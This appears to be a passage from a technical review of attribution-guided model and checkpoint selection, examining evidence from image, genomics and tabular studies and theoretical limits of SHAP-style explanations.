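They also timed how long a directed search took to find the first model that was accurate enough and left the baseline's top feature out of its top three. It succeeded within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets. Those 15 searches took from three seconds, on breast cancer data, to just over 55 minutes, on credit data. The median was 47 seconds, and 14 of the 15 took less than six minutes. On those datasets, someone with a conclusion in mind could quickly find a model to support it.

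The experiments are less informative about choosing among checkpoints. The searches could change the whole analysis, including the type of model, while a team with one training run can choose only among versions of one network. Sharma and colleagues also tried to hide an important feature, whereas a team using attribution-guided selection looks for a model that uses an expected one. Their study shows how easy X-hacking is but presents no evidence that anyone has done it in published work, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is.

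### Why redundant features matter most

Whether a search can succeed depends largely on how much information the features share. Sharma and colleagues showed this with simulated data containing two related features. When the two carried identical information, a model could move SHAP credit from one to the other with no loss of accuracy. When each also carried some information of its own, moving the credit reduced accuracy slightly, and the loss grew as the features had less in common. They conclude that if all the inputs were independent, nobody could change the SHAP values without changing the accuracy.

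The gauges in the river example are almost completely redundant. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no method can rank such features in a way that is correct for each model, stays the same from model to model and avoids ties. This is because some good models rely more on gauge A and others more on gauge B. They checked the proof by computer. In their survey of 77 public datasets, feature rankings were unstable under retraining in 68 per cent.

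When two features are interchangeable, which one a model ranks first can be as random as a coin toss. If the hydrologist's team trains five models of this kind with independent seeds, the chance that at least one ranks gauge A first is 31 in 32, or about 97 per cent. The chance is the same whether or not gauge A is the better guide to the river, so finding such a model has a likelihood ratio of 1. The team can still use the hydrologist's knowledge to choose a model, but the model's agreement adds nothing to that knowledge.

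The type of model affects how unevenly two correlated features can share credit. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. In a simplified account of it, Caraker and colleagues show that the feature picked first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is now the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as much, although their experiments suggest the real imbalance is smaller. In random forests, which build trees separately and average them, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

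Their remedy is to average the SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which cut the rate at which rankings flipped to below 1 per cent. The two gauges would then be nearly tied, which is correct because the rainfall records give no reason to prefer either. The average still depends on which models are included, however. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that published genomics results often summarise whichever models the researchers fitted, so the settings they tried can affect which genes they report. A team that averages should therefore list in advance which models it will include.

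Before comparing any model with the experts' expectation, a team can also measure how much freedom it has in choosing a model. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a score for this from 0 to 1, called explanation hackability. At a score of 1, any feature the experts name will be missing from the most important features of at least one good model.

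## Whether models that agree with experts predict better

Consulting experts helps a team choose among equally accurate models only if the experts tend to favour those that will predict better on new data. The Bayesian argument for breaking ties with expert knowledge assumes that they do. Researchers can test this assumption by choosing some checkpoints with an agreement score and others without it, then comparing their accuracy on new data.

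### The kahikatea experiment

Jia and colleagues ran the most direct test, using 534 photographs and the experts' outlines of the trees. To see whether agreement helps when validation data are scarce, they trained on a random fifth of the photographs (about 107), compared checkpoints on a tenth (about 53) and tested on the rest (about 374). From each run's 50 checkpoints, they picked one by the weighted score described earlier for each of 11 values of α, the weight on accuracy, from 0 to 1. They did this for seven network designs, with ten random divisions of the photographs for each, and averaged the results. The table shows the test accuracy of the chosen checkpoints.

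| Network | Accuracy alone (α = 1) | Best mixture | Agreement alone (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.18% | 82.06% | 79.95% |
| DenseNet | 82.42% | 83.24% | 81.37% |
| Inception-V3 | 82.20% | 82.50% | 76.87% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.72% | 82.99% | 83.08% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.43% | 83.68% | 82.64% |
| SqueezeNet | 82.01% | 81.92% | 77.28% |
| VGG-11 | 84.42% | 84.78% | 83.71% |

Mixing the two measures raised accuracy for six of the seven designs, by between 0.25 and 0.88 percentage points. For SqueezeNet, every mixture did slightly worse than accuracy alone. On 374 photographs, a gain of 0.88 points is about three more correct answers, and 0.25 is about one. The results have no error bars, so it is hard to say whether gains this small would appear again with another ten divisions of the photographs.

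Selecting checkpoints by agreement alone worked poorly for most model designs. It lowered Inception-V3's score by 5.3 points and SqueezeNet's by 4.7, although it was the best selection rule for ResNet-18. Jia and colleagues suggest that the experts' outlines may be biased or noisy.

The column for the best mixture is also too favourable, because it takes the best of nine values of α after looking at the test accuracy. The winning value was 0.3 for VGG-11, 0.5 for ResNet-50 and 0.7 or more for DenseNet. A team using the method would have to fix α beforehand, and would need a further set of photographs to tune it. The team could not tune α on validation accuracy, because α = 1 selects the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and would always win or tie. If the team had set α to 0.5 for every design, the average gain would have been 0.18 points instead of 0.40, and DenseNet and SqueezeNet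 would have lost accuracy.

One part of the results fits the tie-breaker argument. With 53 validation photographs, each photograph accounts for 1.9 points of accuracy, so many of the 50 checkpoints probably tied. At α = 0.9, agreement would have to differ by about 0.17 to outweigh one photograph. When Jia and colleagues scored the seven designs with the same kind of heat map in an earlier experiment, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was smaller than that. Agreement can therefore have done little except break ties at this setting, yet accuracy rose for six of the seven designs, and by 0.2 points on average across all seven. But agreement tends to rise during training, so it may just have selected the later of the tied checkpoints. Breaking ties by epoch or validation loss, which requires no experts, might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this.

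Another result suggests that chance played a large part. Using AlexNet, Jia and colleagues varied how many of the validation photographs had outlines. Selecting by agreement alone led to a test accuracy of 82.3 per cent when a tenth of the photographs (about five) had outlines, and 79.9 per cent when all of them did. In between, accuracy varied with no clear trend and peaked at 82.6 per cent. Jia and colleagues conclude that a few outlines are enough to improve selection. However, if agreement were a reliable guide, more outlines should have made it more reliable, and these swings are up to three times as large as the biggest gain from mixing.

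The agreement scores were also low. In the earlier experiment, which had four times as much training data, the seven designs classified between 93 and 98 per cent of test photographs correctly. Their average agreement was between 0.52 and 0.62, where a random map would score 0.5. Either accurate networks don't need most of the pixels that experts marked, or the heat maps are poor at showing what the networks use.

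### Correlations across many models

Jia and colleagues justify their rule by a correlation between accuracy and agreement. They measured it across the seven finished networks, using four kinds of heat map on each of two datasets. One was the kahikatea photographs, and the other was a collection of 200 bird species in which a box around the bird served as the expert expectation. The eight correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.79. With seven networks, a correlation has to exceed 0.754 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and one of the eight did.

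Within each training run, accuracy and agreement also rose together, for every design and every kind of heat map. This is weaker support than it sounds, since any two quantities that improve during training will be correlated. A team choosing a checkpoint needs to know whether, among the good checkpoints, those that agree more with the experts predict better. Across all 50 kahikatea checkpoints, the correlation with test accuracy ranged, depending on the design, from 0.43 to 0.60 for agreement on the validation photographs, from 0.74 to 0.87 for validation accuracy, and from 0.79 to 0.88 for the best mixture.

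The strongest correlation comes from Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*. They trained 85 networks on the same collection of bird images and measured how well each network's heat maps matched the outline of the bird. The correlation between this match and accuracy was 0.93 for heat maps made with LIME and 0.92 for those made with a gradient method. But the networks varied widely in quality. They included AlexNet, an early design that identified only 51 per cent of the birds.

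A correlation across such a varied group is a poor guide to a choice among similar models. Suppose that accuracy rises with agreement along a straight line, with the same scatter everywhere. If the candidates' agreement scores are spread only u times as widely as those of the whole group, a correlation of r in the whole group becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

among the candidates. With r = 0.93 and a tenth of the spread, r′ is about 0.25. The relation between agreement and accuracy is the same as before, but the scatter now hides most of it.

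Li and colleagues averaged the heat maps of all the networks and scored each network by its similarity to the average. The average matched the birds' outlines better than any single network did. On ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, this score had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy across 81 networks, but there was no positive correlation among the 16 networks of the ResNet family. Checkpoints from one run are probably more alike than those 16 networks, so the overall trend is unlikely to help much in choosing among them.

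### Tests with planted features

Some experiments seem to show that explanations can be used to pick the better of two models. The LIME paper's test with a simulated user was the first, and other researchers have repeated it with new explanation methods.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers*, introduced CLE, a version of LIME that also scores combinations of words, such as "not" together with "bad". They repeated the LIME test using random forests that classified book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. As in the LIME test, they planted ten features in the data and compared pairs of models that tied on validation data but not on test data. Each planted feature was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data.

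The simulated user chose the forest with fewer explanations that contained a planted feature. The user usually picked the better forest, about equally often with CLE and LIME. Picking at random would be right half the time.

As in the original test, the design ensured that the user's distrust was correct. The choice of pairs also guarantees a large hidden difference, whereas two ordinary checkpoints that tie on validation data may differ very little on new data. The test therefore measures whether someone who already knows what to look for can use an explanation to spot a warning sign.

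The method can fail even when the expectation is correct. Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in *GraphLIME* on graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items, in this case scientific papers linked by citations. They added ten noise features, trained pairs of networks whose test accuracy differed by more than 5 points, and showed a simulated user between 5 and 30 explanations. Their own method, GraphLIME, was a useful guide to the better network, while LIME and another established method, GNNExplainer, did only slightly better than chance. They did not require the two networks to tie on validation data, so an ordinary validation set would probably have revealed the accuracy gap without explanations.

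### People choosing between models

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) argues that earlier experiments made it too easy for people to recognise a sensible explanation for themselves, by comparing a model that matched human intuition with one that plainly did not. The LIME paper's comparison of newsgroup classifiers is an example.

The experiment used three models that answer questions about a short passage of text. The good model was a standard language model trained for the task. The medium one was a smaller version that scored about 20 points lower. The bad one looked for the last word of the question and gave its first appearance in the passage as the answer. In each trial, participants saw the words that had most influenced two of the models and chose the model they thought would perform better. The 48 participants, recruited online,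 made 1,440 choices. Some saw explanations based on plain gradients, and others saw integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good model against bad model | 89% correct | 95% correct |
| Good model against medium model | 85% correct | 52% correct |

Both methods helped people choose the better model when the other was absurd. When both models were fairly sensible, people using integrated gradients did no better than guessing, even though the models still differed greatly in quality. In about half of their comments on these trials, participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that integrated gradients may be the more faithful method, in which case engineers might make better use of it than the public did.

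A second experiment shows how much people rely on what they already believe. Participants had to predict what a model would answer, whether or not the answer was right. Without explanations, their predictions matched the bad model's output 16 per cent of the time and the correct answer 48 per cent of the time, even though they saw the model's output after each question. When they saw plain gradients as explanations, their predictions matched the model's output 69 per cent of the time.

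Choosing between two late checkpoints is harder than choosing between the good and the medium model, because the checkpoints are closer in quality and both usually look sensible. The 85 per cent for plain gradients shows that people can sometimes make such distinctions, but the result depended heavily on which explanation they saw.

### Training models to agree

Some researchers go beyond attribution-guided selection and train models to match human reasons. Their work shows what happens to accuracy when agreement is higher than ordinary checkpoints reach.

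Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, used texts in which people had highlighted the words that justified a label, such as "great movie" in a positive review. They trained classifiers on both the usual loss and a second loss that was lower when the classifier responded more strongly to the highlighted words than to random words from the same text. By varying the weights of the two losses, they produced a series of models, from one trained only for accuracy to others trained increasingly for agreement with the highlighted words. They measured agreement by comparing LIME explanations with those words.

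Resck and colleagues did this for three kinds of classifier on three datasets, covering hate speech, film reviews and tweets. In each case, they picked a good compromise between agreement and accuracy and compared it with the model trained for accuracy alone. Agreement rose in all nine cases. Accuracy rose slightly in five, by between 0.09 and 0.56 points, and in three it fell by less than one point. In the remaining case, a simple classifier based on word frequencies gained 7 points of agreement on the hate-speech data but lost 9.35 points of accuracy. These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the compromises by hand from plots of the test results, much as the kahikatea table uses the best α.

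Resck and colleagues explain the trade-off between agreement and accuracy this way: once a model's design is fixed, bringing it closer to human reasons moves it away from the parameters that fit the data best. People highlight enough words to justify a label and may leave out others that help predict it, so a model that ignores those other words loses information. On new texts from the same source, agreement can still help if it stops the model from fitting chance patterns, which may be why accuracy rose in some cases, but there is no reason to expect a large gain. Resck and colleagues also report that their method can improve accuracy on texts from a different source, where a cue that worked in the training data may fail.

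### Telling a model what to ignore

The gains can be much larger when the right cue and the wrong one fit the training data equally well. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case, in which a network had to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird appeared against land and every waterbird against water, so a network could classify them all correctly from the background alone. The test images showed both kinds of bird against both backgrounds. The paper reports worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the network's accuracies on the four combinations of bird and background.

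With ordinary training, DINOv2, a widely used image network, had a worst-group accuracy of 51.6 per cent. The researchers then added a penalty for relying on the background. To find how the network represented backgrounds, they showed it 64 birds against both land and water and averaged the difference in its internal activity. The penalty grew with how much moving the activity in the direction of this average difference changed the output. Worst-group accuracy rose to between 93 and 97.7 per cent, depending on the penalty's exact formula.

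The results depended on how and when the researchers calculated the direction to penalise. When they kept it fixed throughout training, the network learned to represent the background along a different direction, so they recalculated it every 100 steps. In a version of the experiment with most of the network frozen, using the average difference as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90 per cent. Using a direction from a classifier trained to detect the background in the same images gave about 80 per cent.

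Fel and colleagues also tested models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, which is easy to see, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. In the 1,152 training X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 33.3 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for the same kind of model trained on balanced data. Penalising reliance on the drain closed most of this gap.

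In another version, a language model replaced the experts. It scored the internal features that best separated the two groups of patients by how likely each was to be a false cue. The features it flagged included drains, heart-monitor leads and text printed at the edge of the image. Penalties based on these features matched or beat training on balanced data in several cases. However, each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient could change a group's result by 4 percentage points, and even the balanced model did little better than chance on its worst group.

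These experiments suggest that a correct expectation can greatly improve a model when conditions change. They give weaker support for choosing among ordinary checkpoints by agreement, because nothing in the training data encouraged any checkpoint to ignore the background. The researchers also used images of birds against both backgrounds, and X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains, to work out what to penalise. A team with such examples could test every checkpoint on them, which would be a better guide than an agreement score.

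### When stopping early reduces reliance on an unwanted feature

Fel and colleagues also derived a case in which what a model relies on depends on when training stops. They imagine researchers removing an unwanted feature from a trained network and then continuing to train it.

In the river example, suppose the best forecast of the river's departure from its average flow is 2A + B, where A and B are the readings of gauges A and B, each in standard deviations from its average. The hydrologist distrusts gauge B, so the team blocks the direction in which the network represents B. The forecast becomes 2A, which is less accurate. When training resumes with the block still in place, the network gradually learns to represent B in another direction. If training continues long enough, its forecast returns to 2A + B.

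Let a and b be the coefficients on the two gauges, ρ the correlation between their readings and μ the speed of learning. Fel and colleagues use a two-layer linear network with squared error and, for simplicity, keep the speed of learning constant and equal for both inputs. The coefficients then change as follows:

da/dt = μ[(2 − a) + ρ(1 − b)]

db/dt = μ[(1 − b) + ρ(2 − a)]

Just after the removal, a = 2 and b = 0. The coefficient on B starts to grow at rate μ. The coefficient on A also grows, at rate μρ, because gauge A can partly stand in for the missing gauge. Solving the equations gives

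a = 2 + ½(e^(−μ(1−ρ)t) − e^(−μ(1+ρ)t))

b = 1 − ½(e^(−μ(1−ρ)t) + e^(−μ(1+ρ)t))

Each solution contains a term that fades quickly and a term that fades slowly. With a correlation of 0.9, the slow term takes 19 times as long to fade. In the first, fast phase, the network recovers most of its accuracy by restoring about half of the weight on B and putting extra weight on A. In the slow phase, the weight shifts back from A to B, with little further gain in accuracy. The time to stop is between the two phases, when the coefficient on A reaches its peak:

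t = ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] / (2μρ)

With a correlation of 0.9, the model at that moment is about 2.40A + 0.55B. Its reliance on gauge B is a little over half the original level, and only about 4 per cent of the extra error caused by the removal remains.

The next table applies the formulas to three correlations. Its last column shows how much reliance on an unwanted feature the model would have regained by the same time if that feature were uncorrelated with the others. The remaining error at that time would be the same in both cases.

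| Correlation | Extra error remaining | Reliance regained | Reliance regained if uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 62% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 55% | 81% |

At a correlation of 0.1, stopping early gains almost nothing, because gauge A carries hardly any of the missing information and the network can recover its accuracy only by relying on gauge B again. The team can still stop sooner to keep reliance low, but the model will be less accurate, just as it would be if the gauges were unrelated. At 0.95, the highest correlation that Fel and colleagues report, reliance has returned to 53 per cent when 2.1 per cent of the extra error remains, compared with 86 per cent for an uncorrelated feature.

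Fel and colleagues say that the assumption of equal learning speeds is close to the worst case for early stopping. They saw the same two phases in simulations with the loss commonly used for classification. Because the benefit disappears if training continues, they consider such removals better suited to fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, than to the long initial round.

A team could use this result to select a checkpoint by tracking the attribution to gauge A and stopping training when it peaks. The choice of agreement score would matter a great deal, because gauge A's share of the total attribution is highest immediately after the removal, when the forecasts are worst.

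The result does not hold in an ordinary run, where nobody has removed anything. The same equations describe a linear regression trained in small steps, except that both coefficients start at zero. With a correlation of 0.9, both rise quickly towards 1.5, because the two gauges look almost interchangeable at first, and they separate towards 2 and 1 only later. At the stopping time in the formula, the model would be about 1.51A + 1.36B, so it would rely on the distrusted gauge more than the finished model does. If the best forecast were A + 2B instead, stopping early would reduce reliance on gauge B. Whether an early checkpoint relies less on an unwanted feature therefore depends on how useful that feature is compared with the ones it resembles, which the hydrologist's distrust of gauge B does not establish.

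## Whether attributions show what the model relies on

The hydrologist can read which gauge a river model uses from its coefficients, but a team with an image network has only attributions, and if they are wrong it may choose the wrong checkpoint. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of the accurate checkpoints rely on the tree. If the heat map highlights the tree for 90 per cent of the checkpoints that rely on it and 30 per cent of those that don't, a checkpoint whose map highlights the tree has a 56 per cent chance of relying on it. If the map highlights the tree for 90 per cent of both groups, the chance stays at 30 per cent, and selecting by heat map is no better than picking an accurate checkpoint at random.

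### Evidence from genomics

Genomics offers some of the best evidence on this problem, because biologists already know many of the patterns that a good model might use. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach. Proteins called transcription factors regulate genes by binding to short DNA patterns, or motifs. Researchers train a network to predict whether a factor will bind to a stretch of DNA, then compute an attribution score for each letter of the DNA to see which motifs drove the prediction. They can then check whether the high scores fall on a known motif.

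Researchers rarely test these attributions thoroughly. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that used such methods in genomics. A language model extracted the details, and its answers matched a manual check of 100 papers 98 per cent of the time. In 86 per cent of the papers, the researchers used only one method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the explanations, and 2.81 per cent included laboratory experiments. Most papers reported one to three successes without saying how many other examples the researchers had examined, so readers cannot tell whether the maps looked right usually or only in the examples shown.

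Zhou and colleagues then ran their own audit, with five transcription factors, three networks and five attribution methods. For each sequence, they took the stretch of the known motif's length with the highest total attribution and measured how much of it overlapped the true binding site. The table gives the results for one of the networks, Nucleotide Transformer v3.

| Factor | Why they included it | Typical overlap (0 to 1) |
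|---|---|---|
| CTCF | A long, distinctive motif that any method should find | Above 0.5 |
| MAX | Another case meant to be easy | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | A short motif of about six letters | 0.2 to 0.4, but near zero for one method |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in G and C | Near zero |
| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | Near zero |

Even for the harder factors, Zhou and colleagues could find individual sequences where the attributions highlighted exactly the motif, so a paper that showed three of these would look convincing.

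Low overlap can mean that the attributions misrepresent the network or that the network does not use the motif. A network could predict SP1 binding from the high proportion of G and C in the whole sequence, and a faithful map then need not single out the binding site. To separate these explanations, Zhou and colleagues masked letters in order of attribution and tracked the predicted probability of binding, which should fall quickly if the attributions are faithful. For SP1 and TBP, it stayed high through most of the masking with every method. They conclude that no method reliably found what the network was using. But a network that relied on the overall mix of letters might behave similarly, since no small group of letters would matter much. The low agreement scores in the kahikatea experiment are ambiguous in the same way.

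### When attribution methods disagree

In the same audit, different methods often gave different explanations of the same prediction. The highest average rank correlation between two methods' scores was 0.373, for LIME and *in silico* mutagenesis, which changes each letter in turn and records the effect on the output. Another pair had a correlation of −0.021.

These correlations may exaggerate the problem, because they include the many unimportant letters, whose ranking could be mostly noise. Zhou and colleagues also compared the 20 highest-scoring positions. The two methods that agreed most had in common 49 per cent of the positions that either chose, which means they shared about 13 out of 20. The other pairs shared fewer.

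The problem extends beyond DNA. *Challenging the Black Box* (2024) reports an average correlation of 0.17 between attribution maps for a network that identifies wood from images. The maps also differed from the features that expert wood anatomists marked on 270 samples.

Two attribution methods can give different numbers and both be correct, as when gauge A received 6 against an average day and 16 against a dry one. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) points out that some methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, while others divide the output among the inputs. But the choice of method can change which checkpoint ranks first, so a team should check whether it does, for example by ranking its 50 checkpoints by agreement under three different kinds of method. If each method ranks a different checkpoint first,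 the team has no good reason to prefer one of them. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three methods and stopping if they strongly disagree. Agreement between methods is reassuring, although methods that work in similar ways can share the same fault.

### Selecting for consistency

Majdandzic and colleagues looked for a way to choose networks with clear attributions when the true motifs are unknown. To measure how clearly each of their 327 accurate networks picked out the motifs planted in synthetic DNA, they divided the average attribution at the motifs' positions by the average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere. Accuracy did not predict this ratio, so they tried measuring whether the attributions were consistent across sequences, because a real motif should recur where attributions are high, while noise should vary.

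Their simpler measure counts k-mers, which are runs of k letters. With k = 6, it works like this:

1. Compute an attribution map for every test sequence and keep the letters that score in the top tenth for that sequence.
2. Join neighbouring letters into stretches, extend each stretch by two letters at one end, and ignore any that are still shorter than six letters.
3. Count each six-letter run in these stretches and divide by the total, which gives its share p.
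4. Do the same for the complete sequences, which gives its share q.
5. Add up p × ln(p/q) over all the runs.

The result, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the highlighted stretches contain the same mixture of runs as the rest of the DNA. It grows as a few runs come to dominate. Suppose there were only four possible runs, each making up a quarter of the DNA. If one run made up 70 per cent of the highlighted stretches and the others 10 per cent each, the score would be

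0.7 × ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.45

Their second measure uses the attributions themselves, not the letters. It averages them over three neighbouring positions and calculates how tightly the resulting patterns cluster.

Both measures were partly successful. Across the averages that Majdandzic and colleagues list for 26 network designs, the clarity ratio has a correlation of about 0.24 with accuracy, 0.38 with the k-mer score and 0.83 with the second measure. The design with the highest k-mer score had a clarity ratio of 1.57, while the highest ratio for any design was 2.98.

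As with the bird-image networks, much of the 0.83 correlation comes from comparing different designs. Half of the designs applied an exponential function after the first layer, which tends to give clearer maps, and the other half applied ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The correlation is about 0.64 within the exponential group and about 0.11 within the ReLU group. Checkpoints from one run share a design, so these lower correlations are more relevant to choosing among them.

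Majdandzic and colleagues also applied the measures to 26 existing networks that predict how accessible DNA is in human cells. The most accurate networks did not have the most consistent maps. Real DNA has no planted positions to check against, so the researchers looked at the maps of a few networks and judged that the more consistent maps showed known motifs better. Zhou and colleagues criticise this kind of visual check.

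#### Does consistency avoid the experts' answer?

The k-mer score does not use a list of known motifs, so it does not favour a pattern just because experts expect it. If a team selects a checkpoint by consistency and then finds that its attribution maps highlight the expected motif, the match is better evidence than if the team had selected for that motif. Selecting for consistency still makes a match somewhat more likely, because consistent maps have less noise and are easier to match with any recurring pattern.

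Selecting for consistency assumes that the true patterns are short and recur in nearly the same form. This is a weaker assumption than specifying which patterns matter, but it can also be wrong. A motif may matter only when another motif is nearby, and its attributions will then correctly vary.

The score also favours networks that have learned fewer patterns. If N runs are equally common in the DNA and the highlighted stretches contain only n of them, in equal shares, the score is ln(N/n). Doubling the number of patterns a network uses therefore lowers its score by ln 2, about 0.69. Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge that a network that has learned a few motifs well can outscore one that has learned a broader set, even if the broader set describes the biology better.

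Finally, a network that relies on a shortcut can also produce consistent heat maps. If it recognises a disease by the hospital's label in the corner of each X-ray, its maps may highlight the label every time. They would then score well on consistency, even though an expert would notice the mistake. Consistency is therefore more useful for rejecting noisy maps than for deciding which of several clean ones to trust.

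### What the theory rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined whether attributions could ever answer the questions people use them to answer. They studied methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

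Suppose a model forecasts the river's flow from gauge A alone. The gauge reads 8 mm, the forecast is 34 and the average forecast is 25, so completeness requires the attribution to be 34 − 25 = 9. The hydrologist wants to know whether the forecast would be higher, lower or the same if the gauge read 9 mm. The attribution can't show this, because it depends only on the forecast at 8 mm and the average over all days. Changing the model's forecasts for heavy storms would change the average, and so the attribution, even if the model behaved the same at readings near 8 mm.

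Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone uses a feature's attribution to decide which of two ways a model behaves near an input, such as rising or falling as the feature increases. For any complete and linear attribution method, the test's success rates on the hardest model of each kind add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave in almost any way far from the input, as ordinary neural networks are.

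The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might produce models that are easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method was much better than guessing on images.

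The result matters for agreement scores because an expectation such as "the model should respond to the tree" is partly about how the model's output would change if the tree were different. SHAP can correctly divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features without showing this. However, the image tests used single pixels, and attributions may be more reliable for a whole tree.

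Later work supports looking at groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it also gives a positive result for attributions to groups. Scoring agreement over the whole tree is closer to group attribution than checking each pixel separately, although adding up unreliable pixel scores does not make a reliable group score.

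In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) respond by dropping completeness. They show that requiring completeness, linearity and zero attribution for unused features makes methods produce similar attributions, close to the gradient multiplied by the input when the model is nearly linear. They keep only linearity and build attributions from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version, a feature's attribution is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary. This approach gives researchers more freedom to design methods, but a single average still does not show whether the output would rise or fall if the feature changed.

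The theorem limits what users can conclude from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Caraker and colleagues, whose own result concerns rankings that change when a model is retrained, mistakenly describe the theorem as proving that no method can have both properties.

### Checking attributions by changing the input

Defenders of attribution-guided selection can reply that a team can check its attributions by deleting or changing a feature and seeing whether the prediction changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and show that it can work if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, a team tests whether changing the ten pixels that contain a watermark by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. With about 20,000 evaluations of the model, the test would detect such an effect over 90 per cent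 of the time and never raise a false alarm. Their formula implies that a single pixel would take only about five evaluations. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply with the number of features, so a team should decide which features it cares about before it starts.

In genomics, researchers can delete a motif to test whether a prediction needs it, or insert it into random sequences to test whether the motif alone is enough to produce the prediction. Nagai and colleagues describe repeating such tests on many random backgrounds and averaging the results, so that the surrounding sequence does not distort them.

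A similar test for the kahikatea photographs would cover the tree in one copy of each image and an equal area of background in another. If a checkpoint relies on the tree, covering the tree should change its prediction more than covering the background. With 53 validation photographs and 50 checkpoints, testing the original and two altered copies of each photograph would take 7,950 predictions, which is little computation compared with training.

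#### How attributions do on these checks

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, ran simple checks of this kind on models that predict Californian house prices and red wine quality. They kept the models whose error was within 15 per cent of the best model's, which left 16 of the 85 candidates for houses and 27 of the 85 for wine. They then shifted one feature at a time and compared the effect on the prediction with the feature's attribution.

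On the housing data, shifting the top-ranked feature changed the prediction more than shifting the bottom-ranked feature in 94 per cent of cases, for both SHAP and LIME. On the wine data, this fell to 74 per cent for SHAP and 80 per cent for LIME. Between 26 and 33 per cent of the features with almost no attribution still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation.

Spieker and colleagues' comparison between models is more worrying for selection. Under SHAP, two good models had different top features in 10 to 12 per cent of comparisons. In 66 to 76 per cent of those cases, at least one model was no more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. They suggest that such differences often come from the explanation method. If the same is true of checkpoints, a team that chooses between them by their attributions may be basing its choice on errors in the explanations.

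The tests may account for part of the mismatch. SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to an average case, which need not match the effect of a small shift. Spieker and colleagues also note that a failed check does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong, because features can interact.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) give a clearer example in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks to tell images with one cross from images with two. Each training image also had a box, which was in one bottom corner if there was one cross and in the other if there were two. The test images swapped the corners. An ordinary network relied on the box and did far worse than chance on the test images. Another network could not learn this shortcut because its training images were scrambled everywhere except around the crosses. It did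 well on the unscrambled test images, but its average heat map still highlighted the box. A team choosing by heat map would have rejected this good network, whereas moving the box would have shown that the network did not depend on it.

Viviano and colleagues trained networks on medical images to ignore areas that experts had not marked. These methods improved accuracy when conditions changed, but how well a network predicted was not strongly linked to how well its attribution maps matched the marked areas.

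#### Limits of the checks

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose the river model's forecast is 10 + 3 × the higher of the two gauge readings. When both gauges read 8 mm, lowering either one to 5 mm leaves the forecast at 34, so neither seems to matter. Lowering both to 5 mm reduces the forecast to 25. A team should therefore also change groups of features that carry similar information.

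The altered input may also be unlike anything the model has seen. A grey patch in the shape of a tree still shows the tree's outline, and the prediction may change because the patch is unfamiliar. Nagai and colleagues warn that these tests work only if the model behaves reliably on altered sequences, which is not guaranteed. This could also affect the masking test for SP1 and TBP. Covering an equal area of background helps, as does replacing the tree with realistic vegetation. Natural examples, such as the photographs of landbirds over water that Fel and colleagues used, are better still.

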